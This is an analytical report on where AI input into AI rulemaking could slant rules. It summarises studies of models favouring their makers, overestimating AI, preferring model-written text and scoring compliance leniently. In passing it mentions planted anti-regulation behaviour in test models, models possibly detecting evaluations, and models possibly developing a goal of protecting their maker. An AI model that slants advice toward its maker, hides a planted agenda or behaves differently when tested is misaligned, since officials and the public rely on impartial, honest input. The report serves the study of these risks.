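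These claims are hard to test. An issue may be missing from a problem statement because somebody kept it out, or because officials considered it and found it unimportant. Dahl insisted that claims about hidden control need evidence from a series of concrete decisions, and nondecisions, by design, leave little such evidence.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

An official can have the final say and still have little effect on what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". In its model, a superior and a subordinate both try to find out which of several projects is best. If the superior succeeds, she picks her own favourite. If she learns nothing, she approves whatever the subordinate recommends, because a blind choice could be worse.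 The subordinate then has real authority, although the superior could have overruled him.

Let E be the chance that the superior informs herself and e the chance that the subordinate does. B is the value to her of her favourite project. The subordinate's favourite is worth a fraction α of that to her, on average. Leaving aside the effort of studying the question, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

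Suppose a busy official has a 20% chance of working out the best reporting rule for herself, and an AI adviser has a 90% chance. She makes her own choice 20% of the time, approves the adviser's choice 72% of the time, and does nothing the other 8%. If the adviser's choice is worth 90% as much to her as her own, she gets about 85% of the best possible result. If it is worth only 40% as much, she still gets 49%, compared with 20% on her own. Approving the work of an adviser with rather different aims can therefore be sensible, and is not necessarily a sign of laziness.

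The formula also shows why a better adviser can make an official less careful. She gains B(1 − eα) by informing herself. With α at 0.9, this is 55% of B when the adviser is right half the time and 19% when the adviser is right 90% of the time. If studying the question takes effort, she will therefore do less of it when the adviser is better.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. In the model, the superior knows roughly how closely the subordinate's aims match hers, but an official who uses a regulated company's AI model can only guess. It also assumes that a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it, because a bad project would hurt him too, but a language model may recommend something anyway. Both differences make approval riskier than it is in the model.

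Aghion and Tirole list several things that shift real authority to subordinates, including overload, urgency and having more than one superior. These can arise at any stage. An official who signs 200 pages of legal text the night before a deadline has about as little real authority as one who skims an options paper. On this account, an agency should worry most about the points where its staff are busiest and know least, which may well come late in the process.

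### One word in a definition

The invented rule applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Developers usually pre-train a language model to predict text from a very large collection, then train it further to make it more useful or better at particular tasks. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for later training. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is 20% over the threshold. If the rule counts "cumulative" training, the developer has to test the model and report incidents. If a drafter leaves that word out and the rule counts each training run separately, the largest run is 20% under the threshold and the developer doesn't have to do either.

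The 2024 federal proposal contained another such choice, on whether a multiply-accumulate step counts as one operation or two. The figures above count it as two. The table combines the two choices.

| What the rule counts | A step is two operations | A step is one operation |
|---|---|---|
| All training together | 1.2 × 10^26: rule applies | 6 × 10^25: rule does not apply |
| Each run separately | 8 × 10^25: rule does not apply | 4 × 10^25: rule does not apply |

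Only one of the four versions covers the model. The other three would leave it out even if the officials who framed the problem had agreed that powerful models need testing and every options paper had specified 10^26. A press release about the rule would be identical in all four cases, though lawyers or commenters might notice the difference.

A definition like this affects only models near the threshold, unless developers plan around it. A developer that uses 10^27 operations on pre-training has to comply under any of the four versions. But if the rule counts each run separately, a developer that knows this can add as many runs as it likes, keeping each just under 10^26 operations, so the missing word also matters for much larger models.

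Drafters also decide how much to leave to the people who enforce the rule. Barnett and colleagues remark that the EU AI Act doesn't specify what adequate risk mitigation is, and that this gives power to the companies it regulates and makes supervision harder. If the invented rule requires "adequate testing" without listing the tests, whoever evaluates compliance decides what is adequate. How much each of these stages matters therefore depends partly on how specifically the lawyers write. Commenters can also affect this, since agencies sometimes adopt their wording.

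### Applying the rule to a named system

When officials evaluate compliance, they decide whether a particular company's model satisfies the rule. The result can affect a product within days, and there may be no later stage at which someone could correct a mistake. A developer will object if its model fails unfairly, but it has no reason to report that its model passed when it should have failed.

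Checking compliance also involves more judgement than the term suggests. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that testing an AI system properly takes many context-specific judgements that no legislature could specify in advance. The article concerns systems that the US government itself wants to use, but an inspector enforcing the invented rule would face similar choices, such as which dangerous capabilities to look for, how hard to push the model to reveal them, and how many failures are too many. If a language model makes those choices, the official who signs the report has little more than formal authority. LawAI adds that assessing claims about one specific system is much easier than writing rules for all of them, which is some reason to think people could do the job.

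The arrangements for evaluating frontier developers are new. The European Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). National authorities deal with most other AI systems. A panel of 60 independent experts supports both the AI Office and the national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

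The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, security and independent evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

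On 11 September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). No other decision in the six stages affects an AI system as directly as a recall. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what providers tell it (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). For now, much of the evidence comes from the developers, who may have used their own models to prepare it.

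New York is setting up the office described earlier. Illinois is set to require audits from 2028, and California provides for a registry of auditors. Audits add another point where AI input can enter, because an auditor might use a model to score the tests even if a state official reads the full report without one.

The same problem can arise when a regulator relies on a developer's own figures. Suppose a future rule imposed extra duties on a developer once AI did a quarter of its research. If the developer used its own model to estimate that share and the regulator accepted the result, the model's estimate would determine whether the duties applied.

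### Estimates and objections

Impact assessments and consultation summaries fall between these extremes. Neither sets a duty, but both can change an official's mind about one.

An impact assessment depends on its assumptions, and with AI many of them are close to guesses. Suppose the tests in the invented rule cost $2 million per model, developers release 20 covered models a year, and testing halves the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident. The tests then cost $40 million a year. If the chance of an accident without testing is 1%, the expected benefit is $50 million a year and the rule looks worthwhile. If it is 0.6%, the benefit is $30 million and the rule looks wasteful. Nobody has the data to choose confidently between 1% and 0.6%. If an analyst asks a language model for the figure and uses its answer, that answer may determine which option the assessment recommends.

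In an assessment, the choice of what to measure can matter as much as the scores. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) report in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that many policymakers and analysts already use commercial language models to interpret AI legislation, and even to score it. They warn that the results vary between prompts and models, and that users can rarely see the value judgements behind them. Their own tool scores proposals on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They acknowledge that any such list is a value judgement. A rule that mainly protects workers' privacy, for instance, will score higher if the list includes civil rights. But an assessment is only advice, and an official can still choose an option with a poor score, although she may find it harder to defend.

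Consultation summaries determine whose objections reach the people who decide. They can also undo an agenda setter's work, or protect it. In the earlier example, an official faces a single proposal at 30. A university laboratory may write in to explain how a rule at 60 would work, which would give her the missing option. If the summary leaves that letter out, she still has only the adviser's proposal to consider. Schattschneider thought that only a small, well-off minority managed to press their views on government, and a summary that favours long, polished submissions would make that imbalance worse.

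By the time consultation responses are summarized, a draft already exists and officials are deciding whether to change particular words in it. The summaries therefore affect the final duty more directly than an impact assessment does. But an official still has to accept an objection, and a lawyer has to write the change. In the US, the logical outgrowth requirement also limits how far the agency can change the rule without asking for comments again, so the laboratory's letter may come too late to get the rule to 60.

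### Breadth against directness

The arguments for the early and the late stages rely on different ideas of influence. Bachrach and Baratz, borrowing from earlier writers, distinguished the scope of power (the range of matters it covers) from its weight (how strongly it affects them) and its domain (how many people it affects). Their example was the chair of the US House committee that writes tax law, who has immense power over money matters but hardly any beyond them.

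Two measures, breadth and directness, are enough for rulemaking. Breadth is how much of the rule, and how many developers, a stage's work affects. Directness is how few human decisions remain between that work and a duty on developers. Problem framing is broad because it affects every later stage, but it is indirect because other people must choose options, write text and answer comments before any developer has to do anything. A compliance finding may concern only one model, but few or no further decisions are needed before it affects the developer.

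| Stage | Breadth (1 = broadest) | Directness (1 = most direct) | Work that touches AI's constraints | Mostly clerical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem framing | 1 | 6 | Deciding which harms count and what the rule is for | Translating studies, formatting references |
| Option generation | 2 | 5 | Choosing which options to list and which to drop | Putting options into a common layout |
| Impact assessment | 3 | 4 | Choosing assumptions about costs and risks | Adding up figures, drawing charts |
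| Legal drafting | 5 | 2 | Writing definitions, thresholds, deadlines and exemptions | Numbering sections, checking cross-references |
| Consultation summaries | 4 | 3 | Deciding which objections to pass on | Removing exact duplicates, transcribing letters |
| Evaluation of compliance | 6 | 1 | Choosing tests and judging whether results are adequate | Logging arrival times, chasing missing forms |

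The numbers are judgements, and the stages ranked in the middle are close together. For a typical rule, though, ranking the stages by breadth gives the opposite order to ranking them by directness. People who disagree about whether the early or late stages matter most can therefore both be right, by different criteria.

Which measure should count for more depends on how often people correct a slant before the rule is final. Suppose a slanted problem statement would loosen all ten duties in a rule, while a slanted definition would loosen one. People can correct the problem statement at four later stages, but the definition only at the consultation. If each stage has a 30% chance of correcting the slant, the problem statement loosens 2.4 duties on average and the definition 0.7. If each has a 60% chance, the averages are about 0.26 and 0.4. The definition does more harm when the chance is above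 about 54%.

By treating every stage as an independent check, this calculation probably overstates the chance that later stages will correct an error in framing. People who write options start from the problem statement, so they are less likely to question it than a commenter is to question a definition. This strengthens the case for keeping framing free of AI input. However, few problem statements would loosen all ten duties, especially under a detailed statute.

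AI can also make late-stage decisions affect more developers. A lenient human inspector affects only the cases that inspector handles, but if an agency uses one model to score every developer's safety tests, the same leniency affects all of them. LawAI similarly argues that any one civil servant can do only limited harm, whereas a single AI system could eventually do the work of entire bureaucracies.

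Bearing here means how directly a stage decides what AI systems may do, so compliance evaluation and legal drafting rank highest on it. Within each stage, the clerical tasks in the table have almost no bearing, and an agency could hand many of them to a model with little loss. Some are riskier than they look. For example, software that removes duplicate comments may treat two letters as the same when one adds a paragraph about the 72-hour deadline.

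## Whether AI systems lean towards AI and its makers

Legal drafting and compliance evaluation most directly affect what AI systems are allowed to do. This is a reason to keep AI out of these stages only if its input is likely to be wrong or slanted. No published study seems to have directly tested whether language models give slanted advice on AI rules. The evidence comes from related questions, such as how models discuss the companies that made them, what they predict about AI, and how they comment on proposed rules of all kinds.

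### How models discuss their makers

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down controversies about their own makers. They registered their hypotheses and method in advance, so they could not pick a convenient analysis after seeing the results. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly from the New York Times and the technology forum Hacker News, and gave them to 21 models, three from each company. Their 25 prompt templates included requests for a summary and questions about whether the author was biased or the story was grounds for a boycott. Other models then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on its tone, its content and whether it left out damaging facts, and Finke and Casper averaged the three scores. Higher scores meant answers more favourable to the company in the story.

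The partiality measure accounts for some companies having worse scandals than others and some models being favourable about everyone, either of which would make raw averages misleading. Suppose company A's models average 3.0 on stories about A and 2.5 on stories about other companies, while outside models average 2.4 and 2.5 respectively. A's models are 0.5 points more favourable to A than to others, and outside models are 0.1 points less favourable, a difference of 0.6 points. Dividing this by 4, the length of the scale from 1 to 5, gives a partiality of 0.15. Finke and Casper's statistical model makes this kind of comparison and also adjusts for the prompt and the judge. A partiality of 1 would mean that a company's models always gave the most favourable answers about their maker and the least favourable about everyone else.

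| Company | Partiality | Points on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.04 |

For the first four companies, a result this strong would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times. The figures for the other three are consistent with no effect. A lean of this size is detectable only across hundreds of answers.

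In one published example, the researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an article about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model answered that it was not, and added, "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic." An official might reasonably give the same answer. The example is extreme, because the researchers chose the answer whose favourability most exceeded their statistical model's prediction. Two of the 25 templates concern regulation, but the paper gives no separate result for them.

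This experiment is most relevant to compliance evaluation, and to problem framing where staff ask a model to summarise past incidents. Whether the effects matter there depends on how close the decisions are. Suppose an agency scores developers' safety files from 1 to 5 with a pass mark of 3, and the scores form a bell curve centred on the pass mark with a standard deviation of one point, so half the files pass. If the agency's model added 0.14 points to its own maker's files, 56% of them would pass, and if it added 0.59 points, 72% would. Developers far above or below the pass mark would get the same pass or fail result either way.

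Models that favour their maker when discussing the news may not do so when scoring answers, though. Models from the same seven companies acted as judges, and they showed no sign of scoring differently when the story was about their own maker. But they were rating another model's answer, whereas an inspector's work is closer to deciding whether the company did anything wrong.

Developers may also be training the effect away. At all four companies with a clear effect, the newest model was the least partial. DeepSeek's figure fell from 0.133 for V3.2 to 0.048 for V4 Pro, but GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o were nearly equal at 0.031 and 0.032. Finke and Casper warn that the newer models may only have been better at detecting that they were being tested. Two Claude models sometimes disclosed that Anthropic had made them and advised the user to take this into account, which would help an official. But Anthropic's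 models questioned whether a story was genuine in about 22% of answers about Anthropic and 9% of those about other companies.

The experiment cannot show why some models favor the companies that made them. A company may have intended this, or may have trained its models on internal documents that happen to be favorable to it. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model could develop the goal of protecting its maker without anyone training it to.

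### Estimates about AI

A model with no loyalty to its maker could still overrate AI in general. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested 11 models for this. They first asked 100 questions, such as which five careers or investment sectors are the best right now. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list of subjects to study or businesses to start, but in only 41% of the investment lists. Nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such lists, so the researchers call this prominence rather than bias. They add that asking for the best options "right now" may have encouraged the models to mention AI.

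The second experiment compared the models' salary estimates with actual pay. The researchers took 1,002 AI jobs from US Labor Department records and matched them with 1,002 other jobs in the same occupation, industry, state, year and pay level. The models overestimated pay by 11% on average for the AI jobs and by 3.5% for the others. The researchers then swapped the job titles within 495 of the pairs and left every other detail unchanged. An AI title raised the estimated salary by about 10%, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more.

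In the third experiment, AI systems estimated how many degrees and other qualifications US college programmes had awarded in a year. Relative to the true numbers, their estimates were about 28% higher for AI programmes than for similar programmes in computer science, cybersecurity and other neighbouring fields. This result is less reliable than the one on salaries, because about a third of the annual records showed no awards, and among programmes with a record from the previous year the excess was about 15% and only just statistically significant.

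All 11 models leaned the same way in both the salary and the degree experiments. However, Trabelsi and colleagues compared the models with official records rather than with human forecasters. An economist who has read years of excited news about AI might overestimate the same salaries.

These results apply mainly to impact assessment, where analysts predict how many developers a rule will cover and what it will cost them. A model that is "pro-AI" in the researchers' sense can still produce figures that support regulation, because an inflated forecast can raise a rule's estimated benefits as well as its costs. In the earlier example, testing 20 models a year cost $40 million and prevented $50 million of expected harm. Suppose the analyst's chatbot overestimated the number of covered models by 28%. The estimated cost would rise to about $51 million, and the rule would narrowly fail. But if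 every extra model brought its own risk of an accident, the estimated benefit would also rise, to $64 million, and the rule would look better than with the correct count.

### Comments on proposed rules

Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, studied rulemaking, though not rules about AI in particular. Their dataset links 42.3 million public comments to proposed and final rules from 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026. They used it to build DOCKETBench, a test in which a language model reads a proposed rule and suggests changes. The test covers 558 rulemakings. Software splits the model's suggestions and the real comments into separate claims, and a second language model identifies which of them match.

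Across five models, 18% to 30% of the claims matched one that a real commenter had made. More than half made a new point about a topic that commenters had raised. Officials therefore could not use such a model as a stand-in for the public, though the low overlap is not slant in itself and an agency might welcome a few new points.

The evidence of slant comes from cases where a model and a real commenter took a position on the same point. Some models agreed with public bodies that sent in comments up to 68% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B agreed with labour unions only 26% of the time. Real commenters agreed with one another 75% of the time.

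Those two figures come from different models, so the gap between them is larger than usual. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with government commenters only 47% of the time. Agreement rates for GPT-5, the most capable model tested, ranged from 61% with unions to 68% with industry. Spangher and colleagues add that unions' positions were also relatively unpopular with other human commenters.

Only about 5% of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of human claims. About 60% of GPT-5-mini's claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of human ones. Only about 6% of the models' claims were about safety, which was the subject of three quarters of the unions' claims. For a rule about AI, a tool that rarely objects would help the agency's proposal survive, whether it was strict or loose. The shortage of safety arguments is more worrying, since a rule on testing and incident reports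 is mostly about safety.

Instructions did little to correct this. When the researchers told a model to write as a union would, it changed its stance but used much the same arguments. Giving GPT-5 facts from comments on other rules helped more, raising the share of its claims that matched a real claim from 18% to 25%.

DOCKETBench is most relevant to consultation summaries and to drafters who ask a model what objections to expect. The models in the test wrote comments without seeing the real ones. A model that summarises letters is given them, so it has less room to replace the concerns they raise with different ones. Spangher and colleagues expect that a summary could still lean towards procedural concerns, but they did not test this.

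If a summary distorts their comments, commenters could lose a real chance to change the text. Among comments that the researchers linked to a provision the agency later modified, about 11% had some of their wording in the final rule, compared with 26% for provisions the agency added after the proposal. The share of all comments is much lower, because these figures include only comments linked to a change. In a sample checked by human reviewers, the reviewers confirmed 80% of the cases that the software had labelled as direct borrowing.

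Slant can also enter before an agency opens a comment, because people use language models to polish their writing. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that when Google's open model Gemma 3 edited people's posts on controversial topics to improve them, it shifted their stance towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. If many people polished their letters about the 72-hour deadline with one model, officials would still receive its slant even if they read every letter themselves.

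### AI as a judge of AI

A developer may use a language model to write its safety file, and an agency may use one to read it. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested in *AI–AI bias* whether models favour model-written text. They gave five models pairs of descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which item to choose. On average, the models chose the item with the model-written description more often than people did. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

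Writing quality may explain some of this. An early version of *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) found that human judges also picked GPT-4's summaries of research papers 60% of the time. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that nobody told the models who wrote each text, so they may not have been responding to authorship at all. Whatever the cause, a union member who writes a plain letter without AI could lose out to a polished submission.

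Żatuchin reanalysed the published data to see whether each model also preferred its own text. The five models chose their own versions about two percentage points more often than the general pattern predicted. That difference could easily be chance, and the data make an extra preference of more than about four points unlikely. Żatuchin, who runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, asks readers to weigh the analysis with that in mind. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. If newer ones behave the same way, a developer could use any good model to make its safety file more appealing to an AI reviewer, and the file would still be favoured if the agency switched to a competitor's model.

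Other experiments do find that AI judges score their own output too highly, which researchers call self-preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports it in every model tested, all of which handle images as well as text. It was strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and weak in GPT-4o. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen also tended to favour one another. Żatuchin reviews the wider literature and finds a real but small effect that varies a lot between models and comes largely from style. In one study he cites, 20 judges compared answers of equal quality, and eight favoured their own while nine marked their own down. In another, rewriting both answers in the same style cut self-preference by a third to a half. Studies found that models from the same family favoured each other by roughly 3 to 12 percentage points.

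A model's preference for its own output matters in compliance evaluation because inspectors often have to judge a model's output directly, for example whether an answer about a pathogen reveals too much. An agency that avoids using the regulated company's own model as the judge should also avoid closely related models, and could rewrite all the answers in one style before judging them.

*AIReg-Bench* (2025) comes closest to testing compliance evaluation itself. Ten models and a group of people with legal training scored 120 excerpts for compliance with the EU AI Act. The models agreed with the people fairly well. The lowest Cohen's kappa was 0.62, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But some models gave higher compliance scores than the human experts, even though the prompts were designed to discourage flattery and easy agreement. Such leniency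 helps every developer, whichever company made the model.

### Advice on AI regulation

None of these experiments shows how a model would answer an official who asked how strict an AI rule should be. Despite its title, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) studies AI agents playing games.

A model can be trained to argue against AI rules. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes experiments on test models with planted behaviours, one of which is scepticism towards AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation. These experiments are not evidence that any developer has trained a product to do this.

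A model that nobody has tampered with might lean against AI and its makers. According to *POW* (2025), most language models take left-wing and socially liberal positions by default, and most providers' later models lean further that way. People on the left often favour tighter regulation of business, so such a model might recommend stricter AI rules than the average voter would. But a general political lean is a poor guide to specific choices, such as whether to set a threshold at 10^26 or 10^27 operations.

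An AI model's support for regulation would not prove that it is slanted. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that in surveys from 2022 and 2023, 64% of local US policymakers agreed that the government should regulate AI and 16% disagreed. A model that opposed all AI rules would be further from the majority view in those surveys than one that supported some.

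A direct test would be easy to get wrong. *MillStone* (2025) found that all the models tested on its full set of debate questions tended to take the "pro" side, one of them 79% of the time. A model might therefore agree that governments should regulate advanced AI and, when asked the opposite question, also agree that they should leave it alone. A model's stated opinion may also differ from what it does while working. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, models expressed a positive view of atheism but tended to push people's posts against it.

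A better test could apply the job-title swap to regulated industries. Researchers would give a model the same problem statement, cost figures and draft rule twice, once with AI developers as the regulated industry and once with, say, makers of medical devices. If the model consistently recommended looser deadlines or fewer tests for AI, and experts saw no good reason for the difference, that would be evidence of slant. Researchers could repeat the test for each of the six stages and with the model's own maker as the regulated company.

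### Human leanings, and what equal slant would mean

Human advisers lean too. In the DOCKET data, economic issues were the main concern in 63% of industry comments, and legal ones in 67% of comments from law firms. AI developers also employ lobbyists to argue for their interests, but officials usually know who a lobbyist works for and can discount the advice or ask the other side. People's biases also vary, whereas Finke and Casper point out that every copy of a model has the same ones. An agency that reserves a stage for humans removes the model's slant but keeps its own officials' slant, so it is useful to compare the two. None of these studies does so for work on AI rules.

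They do not compare the six stages either. If slant were equally likely at every stage, its likelihood would affect whether an agency should reserve any stage, but not which it should reserve first. Suppose that slanted input would do 6 units of harm at one stage and 3 at another, after allowing for what reviewers catch, and that reserving either stage costs 1 unit. If the chance of slant is 10%, the expected harms are 0.6 and 0.3, and neither stage is worth reserving. At 25% they are 1.5 and 0.75, and only the first is worth reserving. At 50% they are 3 and 1.5, and both are. The first stage has the stronger claim in each case. If costs differ and the agency ranks stages by harm avoided per unit of cost, the chance of slant still doesn't affect the ranking, because changing it multiplies every stage's figure by the same amount.

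There are some reasons to doubt that the chance of bias is equal at every stage. A model can favour its maker only when it can tell that its maker is involved, which would be common in compliance evaluation and rare in drafting a definition of "serious incident". Overestimates of AI's growth will mostly affect impact assessments. But the experiments used different models and scales, so nobody can say whether a partiality of 0.15 is worse than a 10% error in a salary. Some of the difference between stages may also be easy to remove. An agency could delete the company's name from a safety file before a model reads it, although the technical details might still identify the developer.

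## How likely errors and slant are to be noticed at each stage

### Six references that did not exist

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March 2026, and the communications department published it for comment on 10 April. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it on 26 April. The news outlet News24 had found that at least six of the draft's 67 academic references were invented, according to The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*. The journals were real, but editors at three of them confirmed their journals had never published the cited articles. Malatsi thought somebody had probably included AI-generated citations without checking them.

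The drafters, the department's quality control, the minister's office and Cabinet had all let the references through. iAfrica's *Malatsi Tells Parliament Department Only Caught AI-Hallucinated Citations After Media Exposé* reports that Malatsi told Parliament the department learned of the problem only from News24. In an interview quoted in iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, he said his office had commented on the substance from the first draft onwards but "didn't interrogate the bibliography" because it assumed staff would declare any use of AI. Days before the communications department suspended two officials over the affair, the home affairs department suspended two of its own over AI-invented references in an immigration white paper. Cabinet had approved that document too, according to TechCentral's *Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle* (2026).

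A small spot check would probably have included an invented reference. Six of the 67 references were invented, so checking ten at random would have given a 64% chance of picking at least one of them, and checking 26 would have given a 95% chance.

But looking up references could not reveal whether AI had also helped decide what the policy was for or which institutions it should create. The bodies proposed in the draft included an AI commission, an ethics board, a regulator, an ombudsperson and an insurance "superfund". ITWeb's *MPs question minister’s handling of revised AI policy* reports that the department's director-general told MPs that staff had used ChatGPT to edit the document. Malatsi spoke more broadly of undisclosed AI use in "the formulation of the policy".

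Some evidence suggests that the framing came from elsewhere. *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, by the law firm Fasken, points out that the draft built on a framework the government issued in August 2024. *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a note by the law firm DLA Piper, traces parts of the draft to the EU AI Act and to principles from UNESCO and the OECD. But a language model asked for a national AI policy might well recommend following the same three international sources, so an investigator would need the prompts and the earlier drafts to settle the matter.

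Some readers did object to the substance. TechCentral reports that Stafford Masie, a technology investor, complained before the withdrawal that the draft put governance ahead of infrastructure. In *The new national AI policy panel must consider higher education internationalisation*, Ndzendze (2026) noticed that the draft's list of responsible bodies left out the department of higher education. A model or an official could have produced either fault.

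The withdrawal became formal on 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). Malatsi appointed seven outside experts to advise on a new version, and a team from several parts of government is writing it. The team must give the minister its text by 30 November, but Cabinet is not due to see it before March 2027 and would then only approve it for public comment, according to iAfrica's *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. On 17 November, officials told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to give the update it expected, according to iAfrica's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*.

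The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had a similar embarrassment over two reports it published in late 2025. Researchers at a German university, the Westfälische Hochschule, found many passages inconclusive and then discovered that links to the cited sources didn't work, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. ENISA admitted that AI had invented sources, iAfrica reports. In one report, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, so somebody who checked 55 at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding a bad one.

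In both cases, outsiders found the fault with a check that insiders could easily have done. A fault that is easy to check for can still go unnoticed if every reviewer assumes that someone else has checked.

### What makes a fault detectable

A fault is easiest to find when it can be checked against an outside fact, such as whether a journal published an article or whether an incident report arrived within 72 hours. Tasks that can be checked this way also pass Ascher's test, since checking them takes far less work than doing them. Omissions from a problem statement are harder to notice because no outside fact shows which harms it should have mentioned.

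When a task is repeated many times, a reviewer can look for patterns in the errors. One letter filed under the wrong topic could be an accident, but 50 misfiled letters that all ask for a stricter deadline are suspicious. The reviewer can check a random sample instead of every item, since the sample gives a fair idea of the rest.

An independent second version can reveal omissions. If two analysts each miss one important argument in five, and their omissions are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. If the same model produces both versions, the second may miss the same arguments as the first, which would leave the rate at one in five. Using a different company's model is better than running the same one twice, but the two models' omissions are not fully independent.

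Finally, someone harmed by the fault may object. This is the only one of the four conditions that requires no effort from the agency, and courts and comment periods depend on it. It works only if the person can see and understand the fault and has the means to complain.

Objections also tend to come from one side. Suppose a model drafts a long rule and makes 20 random mistakes, of which ten hurt developers and ten help them. The developers' lawyers catch eight of the ten that hurt them. Unions, academics and campaigners have fewer lawyers and catch three of the ten that help developers. The final rule then favours developers, with two mistakes against them and seven in their favour, even though the model had no slant.

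### How many checks it takes

If 2% of comments are misfiled, a random check of 150 comments will find at least one misfiled comment about 95% of the time, because the chance of finding none is 0.98^150, or about 5%.

To find slant, a reviewer has to compare two error rates. Suppose the software misfiles 8% of the comments that want a stricter rule and 4% of those that want a looser one. The number of comments to check on each side is roughly

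n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of showing the difference (the "power" of the test), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. With 8% and 4%, n is about 550, so the reviewer has to check 1,100 comments in all. If the two sides are equally large, 6% of all comments are misfiled, and a check of only 50 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same set of comments therefore takes about 22 times as much work to test for slant as for error.

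Smaller differences are much harder to show. If the rates are 6% and 5%, the reviewer needs about 8,100 comments on each side, more than most consultations attract. Similarly, in Finke and Casper's *Corporate Loyalty*, models' partiality to their makers showed only across hundreds of answers. The reviewer also has to decide which side each comment is on, and using a model for this can introduce the same slant into the test.

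This calculation covers only slant that appears as misfiling. A summary can file every letter correctly and still give a full paragraph to the developers' arguments and only a clause to their critics'. Reviewers could count words or sentences, but to identify slant they would also have to decide how much space each argument deserved.

Each rule has only one problem statement, so an agency can't check for slant by sampling within a rule. It could instead compare problem statements across many rules, some written with AI and some without. Suppose the slant were very strong, and 60% of the statements written with AI led to a lenient rule, compared with 40% of the others. By the same formula, the agency would need about 95 rules of each kind to detect this difference. Even if it wrote ten rules about AI a year, that would take 19 years, and it would have replaced the model many times by then.

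The agency can get a larger sample by testing the model outside the rulemaking, for example by asking it to frame hundreds of invented problems with the industry's name swapped. This would show how the model tends to behave, but not whether the rule's own problem statement is slanted. Ordinary review does not include such testing.

### A transport department tests its consultation tool

The UK's Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, built a tool that reads consultation responses. It first lists the themes respondents raise. Staff read a random sample of responses and correct the list, and the tool then labels each response with the themes it mentions. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) compares the tool with people in two ways.

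In the blind comparison, people analysed 9,100 responses across 11 questions without seeing the tool's output. The tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found (75%), ranging from 57% to 85% across questions. Half of the tool's themes matched none of the people's. Some of these may have been real themes that people had missed or thought too minor to list, and others may have been invented by the tool, but the evaluators did not separate the two.

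In the blind comparison, the tool's labelling had an average F1 score of 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. F1 accounts for both missed labels and wrongly added ones. Suppose a person gives a letter four labels and the tool gives it three, two of which match the person's. The tool has found half of the correct labels (its recall), and two thirds of its own labels are correct (its precision). F1 is twice the product of recall and precision, divided by their sum, which is about 0.57 here.

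In the non-blind comparison, staff working on live consultations saw the tool's output first and changed whatever they disagreed with. The evaluators then compared the original output with the corrected version. By this measure, the tool found 90% of the themes, and its labelling scored 0.93.

| Measure | Blind: people worked separately | Non-blind: people corrected the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
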